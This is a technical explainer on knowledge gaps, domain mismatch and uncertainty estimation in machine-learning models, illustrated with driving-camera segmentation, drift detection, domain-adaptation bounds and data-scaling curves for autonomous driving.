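# Reducing a model's knowledge gaps and domain mismatch during development, and monitoring what remains in deployment

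## Two reasons a trained model fails in use, and what developers can do about each

Developers build a predictive machine learning model from training data, which pairs inputs, such as photographs or patient records, with their correct outputs. They adjust the model until its outputs match the correct ones. A prediction is the finished model's output for an input whose correct output nobody has supplied, and the target domain is the population of situations in which people will use the model. A model can fail there because it learned too little about the task from the training data, or because the target domain contains inputs unlike those in the training data. Developers try to shrink both gaps before release, and somebody has to monitor the residual gap, the part they could not close, after release.

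A car's camera system may learn from daytime city streets in clear weather and then have to work at night and in snow. It performs semantic segmentation, assigning every pixel of an image to a class such as road, sidewalk, person or sky. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) noted in *ACDC* that most of the prominent driving datasets consisted largely of daytime images in clear weather. They drove around Switzerland and labelled 4,006 images of their own, split almost equally among fog, night, rain and snow. A model trained on Cityscapes, one of the clear-weather datasets, had a mean intersection over union of 38.0% on these images. To calculate this score, researchers divide the number of pixels that both the model and the annotators assigned to a class by the number that at least one of them assigned to it, then average the results over all classes.

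Models have since improved a great deal. In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025) further trained one version of a large pretrained vision model on clear images and another on images from all conditions, then tested both on the Swiss collection.

| Further training on | Clear | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images only | 78.6% | 77.0% | 57.8% |
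| All conditions | 78.8% | 82.5% | 62.1% |

The columns contain different scenes, so comparisons across them are rough. Still, the model trained on clear images scored almost as well in snow as in clear conditions (its pretraining may well have included snow images), but about 20 points lower at night. Training on labelled images of the bad conditions raised the snow score above the clear one, but the night score was still nearly 17 points below it. A few hundred night images seem to fix only part of the problem at night.

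### Three kinds of uncertainty

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the usual distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Somebody who speaks no Swahili may give even odds on both questions, but a dictionary settles the one about the word, while nothing settles the one about the coin in advance. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic uncertainty, also called a knowledge gap, because it comes from what the person or model has not learned. Uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the outcome that would remain even if a model had learned everything it could from its inputs. A third kind, domain uncertainty, is about whether a new input comes from the kind of situation the training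 data covered, and it is caused by domain mismatch.

The camera system can have all of these problems. It has a knowledge gap if the daytime images include very few motorcycles. Several models that fit the data equally well may then give different answers about whether a figure is a pedestrian or a rider, and more daytime images would resolve which is right. Snow causes domain mismatch. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, point out that snow-covered objects look quite different from the same objects in clear weather, and that a snow-covered sidewalk is hard to tell from the open ground beside it. Aleatoric uncertainty arises at night, when a patch of pixels may be black whether a wall or a hedge stands there.

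The Swiss dataset includes a record of where that last problem occurs. Annotators first labelled each image by itself and left unclear pixels blank. They then used a clear-weather photograph of the same place and the original video to fill in or correct what they could. Sakaridis and colleagues marked the pixels whose label changed between the passes as "invalid", because the image alone was not enough to identify them.

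Aleatoric uncertainty depends on which inputs are used. The annotators removed much of theirs by adding an input. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes of points that overlap when plotted on one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. The extra feature lowers aleatoric uncertainty but raises epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data. A thermal camera might distinguish the wall from the hedge, but the developers would then have to train the model on infrared images of walls and hedges.

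### One formula for all of them

Brando, Serra and colleagues (2023), in *Standardizing the Probabilistic Sources of Uncertainty*, put the three kinds into a single expression. Write X and Y for the training inputs and outputs, x\* for a new input, y\* for its output, and M for a candidate model, one of the many that the developers' method could have produced. Then

$$p(x^*, y^* \mid X, Y) = p(x^* \mid X)\int p(M \mid x^*, X, Y)\; p(y^* \mid x^*, X, Y, M)\, dM$$

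The probability of a new input together with its output is the product of two factors. The first is the probability of that input given the training inputs, and the second is the average of the probabilities that candidate models predict for the output, each weighted by how plausible the data make that model.

The first factor, p(x\*|X), reflects domain uncertainty. It depends only on the inputs, and it is small for a snowy street if all the training streets were dry. The weights p(M|x\*, X, Y) reflect epistemic uncertainty. If many models that predict different things have substantial weight, the data are not sufficient to choose between them. The last factor, p(y\*|x\*, X, Y, M), reflects aleatoric uncertainty, the spread of outcomes that remains once a model is fixed.

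The parts matter separately because an average can hide disagreement between models. Suppose three equally weighted models give a pale strip beside the road "sidewalk" probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, the same as if all three had given 0.5. More data could help in the first case, where the models disagree, but in the second all three predictions indicate that the image is ambiguous. To tell these cases apart, developers train several models separately and measure how far their predictions differ before averaging them. This ensemble disagreement is the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty. It does not directly measure p(x\*|X), and three models can all give 0.9 to a strip of snow that their training gives them no basis for classifying.

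Brando and colleagues suggest using the formula to diagnose why a model is uncertain. If aleatoric uncertainty dominates, the inputs lack variables that matter for the task, and a single best guess would hide critical information. If domain uncertainty dominates, the system is often receiving anomalous inputs, perhaps because the inputs in use no longer come from the training distribution. If epistemic uncertainty dominates, they say, the family of candidate models may be too restrictive or have a notable bias.

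That last reading is doubtful, at least as a general rule. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that restrictive assumptions tend to make uncertainty smaller. In one of their examples, every straight line that separates the training points gives the same answer for a new point, but the answers differ once curves are also allowed. The models in a family that is too narrow can therefore all give the same wrong answer, so checking for disagreement would not reveal the error. Neural networks can represent almost any relation, so large disagreement among them more plausibly means too little data.

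### Why domain uncertainty gets its own name

Many researchers would not separate domain shift from epistemic uncertainty. In *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) count it as one form of epistemic uncertainty, alongside uncertainty from limited data, randomness in training and a wrong choice of model family. This is reasonable, because domain shift involves ignorance about where the model is valid, which developers can in principle reduce. Brando and colleagues accept this, and reserve "epistemic" for the model part of the formula partly for convenience. In safety engineering, Gansch and Adee (2020), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, add a third category to aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. They call it "ontological" uncertainty, the possibility that a model omits something whose existence nobody suspected, and give the example of an astronomer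 who has an excellent model of two planets but has never heard of the third. Reducibility does not neatly separate the categories either, since Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that some epistemic uncertainty remains even with unlimited data of the same kind.

The two are worth keeping apart here mainly because their remedies differ. Another hundred thousand daytime images may teach the camera system about motorcycles, but none of them will show night, which is outside the support of that source (the set of inputs it can produce).

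The two can also differ on a single input. In a toy regression by Brando and colleagues, one stretch of the input range holds few training points, so domain uncertainty there is high. The models in an ensemble still agree closely there, because the data on either side make the curve's shape clear. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, found something similar with images. They trained five classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, and tested them on a mixture in which one image in five showed a house number instead. Disagreement among the five was not systematically higher on the house numbers. When they discarded the images with the highest uncertainty and measured accuracy on the rest, ensemble disagreement was the least effective of the uncertainty measures they tried. Weighting the prediction by the true probability of the input worked much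 better.

But no deployed system has access to that true probability. Aldomà and colleagues acknowledge that p(x) is very hard to estimate for data as complex as photographs, and that image-generating models sometimes assign higher probability to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. They also acknowledge that once the factors are multiplied together, the product doesn't show which kind of uncertainty made it small. The case for treating domain uncertainty as a separate concept is therefore much stronger than the case for any particular way of computing it.

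### Shifts in the inputs and shifts in the answers

Mismatch can exist at release or develop later. The joint probability of an input x and its correct output y is p(x)·p(y|x), and either factor can change. Covariate shift is a change in p(x), the distribution of inputs, while p(y|x), the relation between input and correct output, stays the same. This happens, for example, when the car drives more at night. Concept drift is a change in p(y|x) over time. Suppose the people who define the camera's classes decide that somebody standing on an electric scooter is now a "rider" and no longer a "person". The model's previously correct label would then be wrong, even though the streets look the same.

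Research on data streams has its own names for these. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) uses "virtual drift" for a change in p(x) and "real drift" for a change in p(y|x), and adds that detectors can find virtual drift without labels but typically need labels to find real drift. This is because anything a monitor computes from the inputs alone, such as average brightness, the model's prediction, its confidence, or the disagreement among five models, is a function of x. If p(x) has not changed, the distribution of every such function is also unchanged, whatever has happened to p(y|x). An alarm triggered by unusual values of these functions will therefore go off as often after the drift as before it.

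*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a version of this for models that rank company shares. Under pure concept drift, no way of pooling fixed per-prediction error scores beats chance. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which pure concept drift left all of its label-free indicators exactly unchanged, as the argument requires.

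Real shifts usually change both which inputs occur and which outputs are correct for them. Li and colleagues mention that a sidewalk wet with rain is easily confused with a road, so rain changes which images occur and also what a dark, smooth strip is likely to be. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) counts such mixed drift among the detectable kinds. A label-free alarm then shows that the inputs have changed, but not whether the correct outputs for them have changed too. To find out, the operator needs correct outputs for recent inputs, which *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes as costly and slow to obtain in medicine. Street scenes are also slow to label, and annotators of the Swiss dataset needed 3.3 hours per image on average.

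### Measures and monitors

Developers have five main ways to shrink the gaps:

- More of the same data: further examples from a source already in use, aimed at knowledge gaps within the situations it covers.
- Different data: examples from situations the training data lacked, such as labelled images of night and snow.
- Synthetic data: artificial examples from a simulator or an image generator, for conditions that are expensive or dangerous to record.
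- Other training methods: changes in how the model learns, including methods that use unlabelled images from the target domain.
- Retraining: fitting the model again on recent data after the inputs or the correct answers have changed.

For the residual gap they have two kinds of monitor:

- An out-of-distribution detector scores single inputs by how unlike the training data they seem.
- A drift detector compares batches or streams of field data, or of errors, with an earlier reference.

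Developers can also restrict the conditions in which a system may operate, which Gansch and Adee list as a form of prevention. A camera system that switches off at dusk needs no night images for training, but it must be able to recognise dusk. The US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether Tesla's driver-assistance system FSD fails at a similar task, detecting that poor visibility has degraded its own performance and warning the driver in time. The inquiry covers an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. The summary that accompanied its upgrade to an engineering analysis lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. These allegations are still under investigation, but they show that a monitor can also fail, and that poor visibility may cause the monitor and the model to fail at the same time.

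The evidence comes in several forms, which support different conclusions. A proof establishes what no method can do under stated assumptions, but somebody still has to check whether a given system meets them. Controlled experiments, in which researchers vary the training data or method and hold the rest fixed, can show that a measure caused an improvement on the benchmark they used. Researchers who test monitors usually choose the foreign inputs themselves, so their detection rates may not hold for the inputs a system receives in use. In a replay study, researchers run a model over past records in time order, as if it had been in use. This shows how fast its errors would have grown and whether retraining would have helped, but not how drivers or doctors would have responded to its predictions. Studies of systems in use do capture those responses, though usually without a comparison group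 and often with few correct outputs to check against. A single case, followed closely, can show how people looking for a gap missed it, but not how often that happens.

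## What theory says more data can and cannot remove

Surveys and textbooks usually define epistemic uncertainty by how it can be removed. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, describe it as uncertainty "which can be explained away given enough data", and much of the later literature adopted that description. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, also presents epistemic uncertainty as the part that more samples reduce, and suggests that reducibility could serve as its definition. If this were true without qualification, a developer could close any knowledge gap by collecting enough data.

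### The experiment behind the claim

Kendall and Gal trained one network to estimate the distance to the surface at each pixel of a single photograph, using the 400 training images of Make3D, whose distances come from a laser scanner. They trained another to do semantic segmentation, using CamVid's 367 training images of road scenes. They trained a version of each network on a quarter, a half and all of its images. To measure epistemic uncertainty, they used a substitute for an ensemble that takes less compute. They ran the same network 50 times on each test image, each time with a random fifth of its units switched off, and took the variance of the predictions.

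| Share of training images | Test images | Epistemic variance, distance | Epistemic variance, segmentation (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | Same collection | 7.73 | 1.96 |
| Half | Same collection | 4.38 | 1.66 |
| All | Same collection | 2.78 | 1.36 |
| Quarter | Indoor rooms | 15.0 | 10.9 |
| All | Indoor rooms | 4.87 | 11.8 |

On test images from the same collection, both the epistemic variance and the errors fell with each addition of data. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty showed no trend. This is good but limited evidence for the textbook claim.

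The last two rows come from a collection of indoor photographs that neither training set resembles. After training on four times as many road scenes, the segmentation network was slightly more uncertain about rooms, but the table has no error bars, so the rise may be noise. Kendall and Gal conclude that enough training data explains away epistemic uncertainty, "but not for out-of-distribution data". However, the distance network's variance on indoor rooms fell by two thirds. Since they gave no error figures for the rooms, the table does not show whether the network had learned something useful about rooms from outdoor scenes or had only become more confident.

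### Uncertainty that more of the same data never removes

Young proved the parenthetical claim as a theorem, using a very small example with two regions of inputs. All the training data come from the first region, and the model has to predict in the second. A hidden fact J, equally likely to be 0 or 1, determines the labels in the second region but does not affect those in the first.

For example, suppose a town's snowploughs always pile snow on the same surface, either the sidewalk or the grass strip next to it, and a camera system has to label what lies under the pile. Photographs of dry streets contain no information about which surface the ploughs use, so even a million of them would leave the two possibilities equally likely. One labelled photograph taken after a snowfall would show which it is.

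To classify this uncertainty, researchers usually split an entropy into two parts. The entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is

$$h(p) = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

It is zero when the outcome is certain and ln 2, or about 0.693, at even odds. The unit is the nat. Write D for the training data and Y\* for the label to predict. Then, averaging over the datasets that might have come up,

$$\underbrace{H(Y^*\mid D)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(Y^*\mid J, D)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(J;Y^*\mid D)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

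The aleatoric part is the uncertainty about the label that would remain if J were known. The epistemic part is the mutual information between J and the label, or how much learning J would reduce uncertainty about the label. In the snowplough example, knowing the ploughs' habit removes all the uncertainty, so the aleatoric part is zero and all 0.693 nats are epistemic, no matter how many dry streets D contains.

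This contradicts the textbook definition. If epistemic uncertainty is the part that vanishes with more training data, then this uncertainty is not epistemic, because it never vanishes. The usual scheme has only one other box, the aleatoric one, and the aleatoric part is zero. Young concludes that no classification can satisfy both the field's measure and its definition, and proposes three classes instead of two:

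- Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for somebody who knows J.
- Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty goes away with more data from the same source.
- Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty goes away only with data from elsewhere.

A shortage of motorcycles in the daytime images would be sample-reducible, while the lack of any night images is mechanism-reducible. This scheme therefore treats domain mismatch as a kind of epistemic uncertainty with its own remedy.

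### What ten samples from elsewhere are worth

Real ploughs are less consistent, and Young also works out a noisy version in which the labels in the unseen region match J only 90% of the time, an error rate of 0.1. Somebody who knew J would still face h(0.1) = 0.325 nats of aleatoric uncertainty, so the epistemic part is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. No amount of data from the training region changes this.

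A labelled sample from the unseen region, which Young calls a probe, is now good but imperfect evidence about J. After k probes the epistemic uncertainty is at most

$$\left(2\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}\right)^k$$

where ε is the error rate. The quantity in brackets measures how much the label distributions for J = 0 and J = 1 overlap. With ε = 0.1 it equals 0.6, and ten probes give 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. That is a generous ceiling: adding up all the possible outcomes of ten probes gives about 0.0008, and a single probe already lowers the uncertainty from 0.368 to 0.146.

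What if the usual source does contain the odd snowy street? Suppose one training sample in 1,000 comes from the otherwise unseen region. Young proves that at least a quarter of the original uncertainty, 0.092 nats, remains as long as

$$n\,\eta\,(1-2\varepsilon)^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where n is the number of samples and η the share that comes from the rare region. For η = 0.001 and ε = 0.1 this holds up to n = 781. The reason is simple enough. With 781 samples there is a 46% chance that not one of them comes from the rare region, and in that case all 0.368 nats are still there.

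If the share η is above zero, the uncertainty eventually falls to zero, so the textbook definition fails outright only when η is exactly zero. But the number of samples needed grows as 1/η. When η is one in 1,000, a developer needs about 10,000 samples to get ten probes, but only ten if someone collects them after a snowfall.

### How more data can raise the measured uncertainty

One would at least expect useless data to be harmless to the measure. Young shows that they can push it up. The amount by which a new observation Z lowers the epistemic uncertainty is, on average,

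$$I(J;Z\mid D) - I(J;Z\mid Y^*, D)$$

This is the information Z carries about J, minus the information Z would carry about J if the answer Y\* were already known. For an observation from a region that reveals nothing about J, the first term is zero. The second term cannot be negative, so the epistemic uncertainty stays the same or rises.

In Young's simplest illustration, J and Y\* are independent coin flips, and a sensor reports only whether they match. Before the report, knowing J would not help predict Y\*, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero. Afterward, knowing J would determine Y\*, so the epistemic uncertainty is 0.693 nats. The odds on Y\* are even throughout, so the prediction has not become worse, although the epistemic measure alone would suggest that it has. Uncertainty that looked like chance has become uncertainty that learning J would remove. Since total uncertainty cannot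 rise on average as data accumulate, the aleatoric part must fall on average by at least as much as the epistemic part rises.

Young also measured the effect on random smooth curves. Two candidate models behaved identically between −3 and 3, where all the training points lay, but differed in how widely their curves varied outside that range. For a prediction at 4, the epistemic uncertainty rose from 0.0115 nats with two training points to 0.0145 with 32, an increase that was small in absolute terms but very consistent. At 8, far from the data, the measured uncertainty was flat. With a different pair of candidates, which could eventually be distinguished using the training data, the uncertainty rose until there were about 12 points and then fell. A developer therefore cannot judge from a rise in epistemic uncertainty whether a round of data collection was useful.

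### Why an ensemble can agree and still not know

All these values come from formulas that require knowing the whole set-up, so developers of real systems have to rely on ensemble disagreement instead. Young examined two kinds of training and found that disagreement does not track epistemic uncertainty in either.

In one example, the networks train on a huge number of versions of the problem, as if on data from many towns, half with one ploughing habit and half with the other. For a new town that has supplied data only from dry streets, the best possible forecast is 50%, and with enough training every network gives that forecast. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on the noisy example. Their disagreement fell from 0.231 nats after ten training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368.

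An ensemble whose members all give 0.5 can therefore be missing knowledge that more data would supply, even though the usual reading is that the image is ambiguous. In Young's example, all the networks give 0.5 because each has correctly learned to hedge, and a few labelled samples from the right town would move them close to 0.9 or 0.1. A calibration check across many towns does not reveal the problem, because the 50% forecast comes true half the time. Some labelled snow photographs from a single town would reveal it, but the same photographs would also close the gap.

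The other kind of training is closer to how developers usually build an ensemble, with several models that learn from one fixed dataset and differ in their random starting weights. Young analyses linear models with more weights than data points, so that many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. Training moves the weights only in directions that the data constrain, and in all other directions they keep their starting values. The variance of the ensemble's predictions for a new input x is then

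$$\alpha^2\lVert Px\rVert^2$$

where α is the spread of the starting weights and Px is the part of x that lies in the unconstrained directions. If the true weights have spread τ, the correct variance is τ²‖Px‖². An engineer who doubles α quadruples the disagreement without any change in what the data reveal.

This result seems less damaging than the collapse. The ensemble is wrong by the same factor, (α/τ)², for every input, so it still ranks inputs in the right order, which is enough for a monitor that only has to flag the most uncertain few per cent. After a collapse, there is hardly any disagreement left to rank inputs by. Young places real ensembles somewhere between these extremes, but the theorems do not determine where. The five image classifiers of Aldomà and colleagues disagreed no more over house numbers than over familiar pictures, which looks more like the collapse, although that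 experiment was not designed to find the cause.

Some uncertainty also remains no matter how much data is added, but does no harm. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer and more units than the task needs. Swapping two units along with their weights, or splitting one unit's contribution between two, leaves the network's function unchanged, so even infinite data cannot distinguish between these settings of the weights. Uncertainty about the weights therefore persists while uncertainty about the predictions disappears, and measuring the spread of the weights would show a gap that affects no prediction.

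### Bias that looks like noise

An ensemble can also miss a knowledge gap inside the region the training data cover. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, look at networks that predict both a value and the variance of the noise around it. Such a network learns the variance from the size of its own errors. If f(x) is the true mean, f̂(x) the predicted one and σ²(x) the true noise variance, the learned variance is on average

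$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2(x)] = \left(f(x)-\hat f(x)\right)^2 + \sigma^2(x)$$

Suppose the true mean is 10, the network predicts 7 and the noise variance is 1. The network will then estimate the noise variance as 10, which is the true variance plus the squared prediction error of 9. A better model could correct that error, but the network includes it in the aleatoric estimate, which developers believe they cannot reduce.

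This can happen even when the model family is broad enough. Developers restrain very flexible networks to keep them from memorising noise, for example by penalising large weights or stopping training early. The restraint also flattens sharp features of the true relation. Because it applies to every member of an ensemble, the members all miss the same features and their predictions agree.

To demonstrate this, Jiménez and colleagues used a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, with almost no noise, and runs smoothly on the right, with a lot of noise. An ensemble of ten networks smoothed over part of the oscillation. It counted the resulting errors as noise, and the networks' predictions differed little there. With 100 training points, the ensemble's predictions were off by 0.147 on average over the whole curve, while its epistemic variance, the estimate of what it had not learned, was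 0.007 (a spread of about 0.08). With 500 points, the average error was 0.100 and the spread about 0.06. More data reduced the bias, but at both sizes the spread was smaller than the average error.

The ensemble also does not capture all the variation it is supposed to. Its members all train on the same dataset, so their disagreement reflects random starting weights and data order, but not chance differences in which data were collected. When Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 fresh datasets of 100 points and trained ten networks on each, the variance of the predictions was 0.041, about six times the ensemble's. They report similar problems on a real taxi dataset.

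A developer who trusted the aleatoric estimate might stop collecting data or buy a better sensor when a less constrained model would have solved the problem. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, on held-out data or with the help of domain experts. The held-out check is difficult because squared errors on held-out data also combine bias and noise. Several independent measurements at the same input would separate the two, since only noise makes the measurements differ.

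### A bound on the error in the target domain

An older line of theory leaves uncertainty aside and asks directly how many mistakes a model will make after a change of domain. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier h that learns from labelled data in a source domain S and then has to work in a target domain T. Its error rate ε in the target domain satisfies

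$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

apart from a sampling term that shrinks as the developers gather more unlabelled inputs. The divergence d(S,T) depends on the family of classifiers under consideration. To compute it, take any two classifiers from the family, compare how often they disagree with each other in the source domain and in the target domain, find the pair for which these frequencies differ most, and double the difference. The joint error λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in the family can reach.

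To prove the bound, let h\* be the classifier that reaches λ. In the target domain, h's error rate is at most h\*'s error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½d higher than in the source domain. In the source domain, it is at most the sum of their error rates, because they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

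Developers lower the source error with more of the same data and better training, but this work is sure to improve only that term. To lower the divergence, they have to make the inputs of the two domains more alike, either by collecting training data closer to the target domain or by transforming the inputs so that the classifier receives similar inputs for, say, snowy and dry streets. They can estimate the divergence without any labels by training a second classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. The more accurate this second classifier is, the larger the divergence.

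The joint error is the hardest term to lower or estimate. To lower it, developers need features, or a family of models, for which one rule works in both domains. To estimate it, they need labelled target data, and as Ben-David and colleagues point out, anyone with enough such data would not need to adapt a source classifier. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists later bounds, about two thirds of which contain a term that nobody can estimate from the available data. It also lists several proofs that unlabelled target data can be insufficient even under favourable assumptions.

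Reducing the divergence can increase the joint error. DANN, a well-known method, trains a network to produce features that don't reveal which domain an input came from. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a finding that the lowest achievable joint error was much higher on these features than on those of an ordinary pretrained network. For example, an encoder that removes every difference between day and night may also remove the information that distinguishes a wall from a hedge.

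Ben-David and colleagues also ask how to weight the two domains when some labelled target data are available. According to their bound, source data stop being useful once the number of target examples exceeds d/A², where d now stands for the complexity of the family and A for the total divergence, including joint error. They used d = 1,601 and A = 0.715, which are close to the values for a real task, classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative. These values put the threshold at about 3,130 target examples. Above it, even an infinite supply of source data is best ignored, because source data bias the classifier towards a rule that is slightly wrong for the target, and adding more of them does not remove that bias.

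The figure of 3,130 should not be taken as a forecast. With book or DVD reviews as the source, the estimated distance alone put the error bound well above one half, so it guaranteed nothing better than a coin toss. Ben-David and colleagues say that their curves are not numerical proxies for the true error. The curves did match the general pattern in their experiments, where more distant sources gave higher error and the best classifier put more weight on target data as the amount of it grew. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) attributes the looseness of the basic bound to its not accounting for any adaptation the developers carry out.

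The bound is uninformative for the snowploughs. Two rules can agree on every dry street and disagree on every snowy one, so half the divergence is 1 and the bound permits an error rate of 100%. A bound that loose is appropriate in that case, but for a family as flexible as neural networks it would be just as loose for a system that performs well. Snowy photographs are easy to tell from clear ones, yet the model that Shapiro and colleagues trained on clear images scored less than two points lower in snow.

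### Reducible by which data?

Few researchers would argue that more of the same data removes every knowledge gap. The best reply to Young is that "reducible" always meant reducible by some kind of data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman write that additional information can reduce epistemic uncertainty "in principle". They add that the meaning of "reducible" depends on the setting, as in their example of the added feature.

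Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, make the reply precise. They define reducible uncertainty as the difference between the model's uncertainty now and its uncertainty after unlimited further data from a stated source. On this view, the mutual information is only an estimate of that difference, and sometimes a very bad one. In the noisy snowplough example, the reducible uncertainty depends on the source, so there is no contradiction. It is zero if the source is dry streets, which makes the estimate of 0.368 wrong, and 0.368 if the source is snowy streets, which makes the estimate right.

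The reply succeeds, but it gives up the idea that a model has a fixed amount of epistemic uncertainty about an input, regardless of which data could be added. Anyone reporting a figure also has to say which data could reduce it, as Young's three classes do. Young expects most practitioners to give this reply if asked, but objects that their work still assumes the definition that few would defend. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by sampling more from the same source. Researchers validate new estimators by showing that their estimates shrink as the dataset grows, and at least one widely used estimator has this shrinkage built into its formula.

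That objection is fair when the data source lacks the missing region. But a fleet of cars that sends back the frames its models are unsure about samples from the streets where the cars drive, so it will start collecting images of snow on the first day it snows, provided the models are unsure about snow.

### From the theorems to a real system

Young's example works because the training region contains no information about the hidden fact. Real domains usually have much in common, so a network that has learned to recognise kerbs on dry streets may recognise some of them under snow. No theorem determines how much carries over in a given case. Only experiments can measure that, or how much collecting different data helps.

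Young offers a test for whether more data from the current source could help. If the source carries no information about the hidden fact, epistemic uncertainty can never fall as data accumulate, so a statistically significant fall refutes the hypothesis that the source is uninformative. On artificial data, the test rejected that hypothesis in all ten runs where the source was informative and in none of the ten where it was not. Uncertainty that stays flat is inconclusive, because the source may be useless or the model may just be learning slowly. The test requires either full knowledge of the candidate models and their probabilities, which developers have only for artificial problems, or a trustworthy estimator of epistemic uncertainty, which an ensemble is not. Young leaves open whether developers could get weaker evidence for a real network.

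The epistemic variance of Kendall and Gal's distance network on indoor rooms fell from 15.0 to 4.87 as the outdoor training set grew. This drop does not by itself refute the hypothesis that outdoor scenes have nothing to teach about rooms. The variance was estimated by switching units off at random in a single network, and the network might have become just as confident without learning anything about rooms. Finding out would require comparing its predictions with measured distances in the rooms.

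## Experiments on adding data: how much, which kind and from where

Before paying for more data, developers can estimate how much they need. They train the same model on several amounts of data, plot its error on test examples against the amount, and extend the curve. This plot is a learning curve, and it often follows a power law with a floor:

$$y = \epsilon_\infty + \beta x^{c}$$

Here y is the error, x is the amount of training data, and ε∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited data from the same source. β sets the size of the part of the error that more data can remove, and c, a negative number, sets how fast that part shrinks as x grows.

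Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, fitted such curves to a model that learns to drive by imitating people. From a front camera image, the car's current motion and a navigation command, it predicts the car's path over the next three seconds. They trained it on ten datasets, from 16 to 8,192 hours of driving, and tested it in regions absent from the training data. The error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions after three seconds. With the error at 16 hours scaled to about 1, the fitted curve is

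$$y = 0.543 + 1.358\,x^{-0.396}$$

At 8,192 hours this gives an error of 0.581. Suppose the developers want an error 1% lower, 0.5755. Subtracting the floor leaves 0.0325, dividing by 1.358 gives 0.0239, and raising that to the power −1/0.396 gives about 12,400 hours. The 1% improvement would take about 4,200 more hours (Naumann and colleagues give about 4,000). They estimate that a 3% improvement would take around 29,000 more hours and a 5% improvement 273,000. The floor is 6.6% below the error at 8,192 hours, so on this curve no amount of data would produce a 7% improvement.

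*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) derives the shape of the learning curve from how often situations occur. Suppose a model masters a situation after one example. If K situations are all equally common, the share unmastered after D samples is e^(−D/K), so 5,000 samples leave less than 1% of 1,000 situations. If a few situations are very common and the rest are increasingly rare, the unmastered share follows a power law instead, because later samples mostly repeat situations the model has already mastered.

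### Forecasts that were too optimistic

To test how well learning curves predict data needs, Naumann and colleagues fitted them to the datasets of up to 2,048 hours. They then used the curves to calculate how many hours it should take to reach the error they had measured at 8,192 hours.

| Manoeuvre | Share of data | Error at 4,096 h | Error at 8,192 h | Hours forecast for the latter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
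| All | 100% | 0.936 m | 0.912 m | 4,793 |
| Lane keeping | 91.8% | 0.903 m | 0.880 m | 4,931 |
| Lane change | 3.0% | 1.583 m | 1.543 m | 10,000 |
| Turning | 5.2% | 1.793 m | 1.731 m | 2,789 |

A developer who trusted the overall forecast would have collected a little over half the data needed. The forecast for turns was too low by a factor of three, and only the forecast for lane changes was too high.

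The gains also differed by manoeuvre. In the curves fitted to all ten datasets, error fell by about 42% for lane keeping, 41% for turns and 30% for lane changes as the data grew from 16 to 8,192 hours. At 8,192 hours, turns and lane changes still had nearly twice the error of lane keeping, and a randomly chosen extra hour of data contains few of either.

Some of the remaining error came from the model. A network with a larger image encoder matched the smaller one's final overall error with about 3,000 hours of data, and its final lane-change error with 1,815 hours. Two extra cameras, tested with 512 hours of data, made almost no difference to lane keeping but reduced the error in turns and lane changes by 4–5%. The "floor" in a learning curve therefore depends on the model and its inputs, and is not a measure of the aleatoric uncertainty of driving.

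A more serious problem appeared when the models had to steer in two simulated highway scenes with little traffic. The distance they drove before leaving the road increased with training data up to 256 hours, then levelled off at around 1 km, although the prediction error kept falling. Naumann and colleagues attribute this partly to covariate shift. Every image in the prediction test comes from a car with a human driver, but a model that steers makes small errors, which bring the car to positions the human drivers seldom got into. More hours of good driving add few examples of recovering from such positions, so Naumann and colleagues suggest generating recoveries and training on those.

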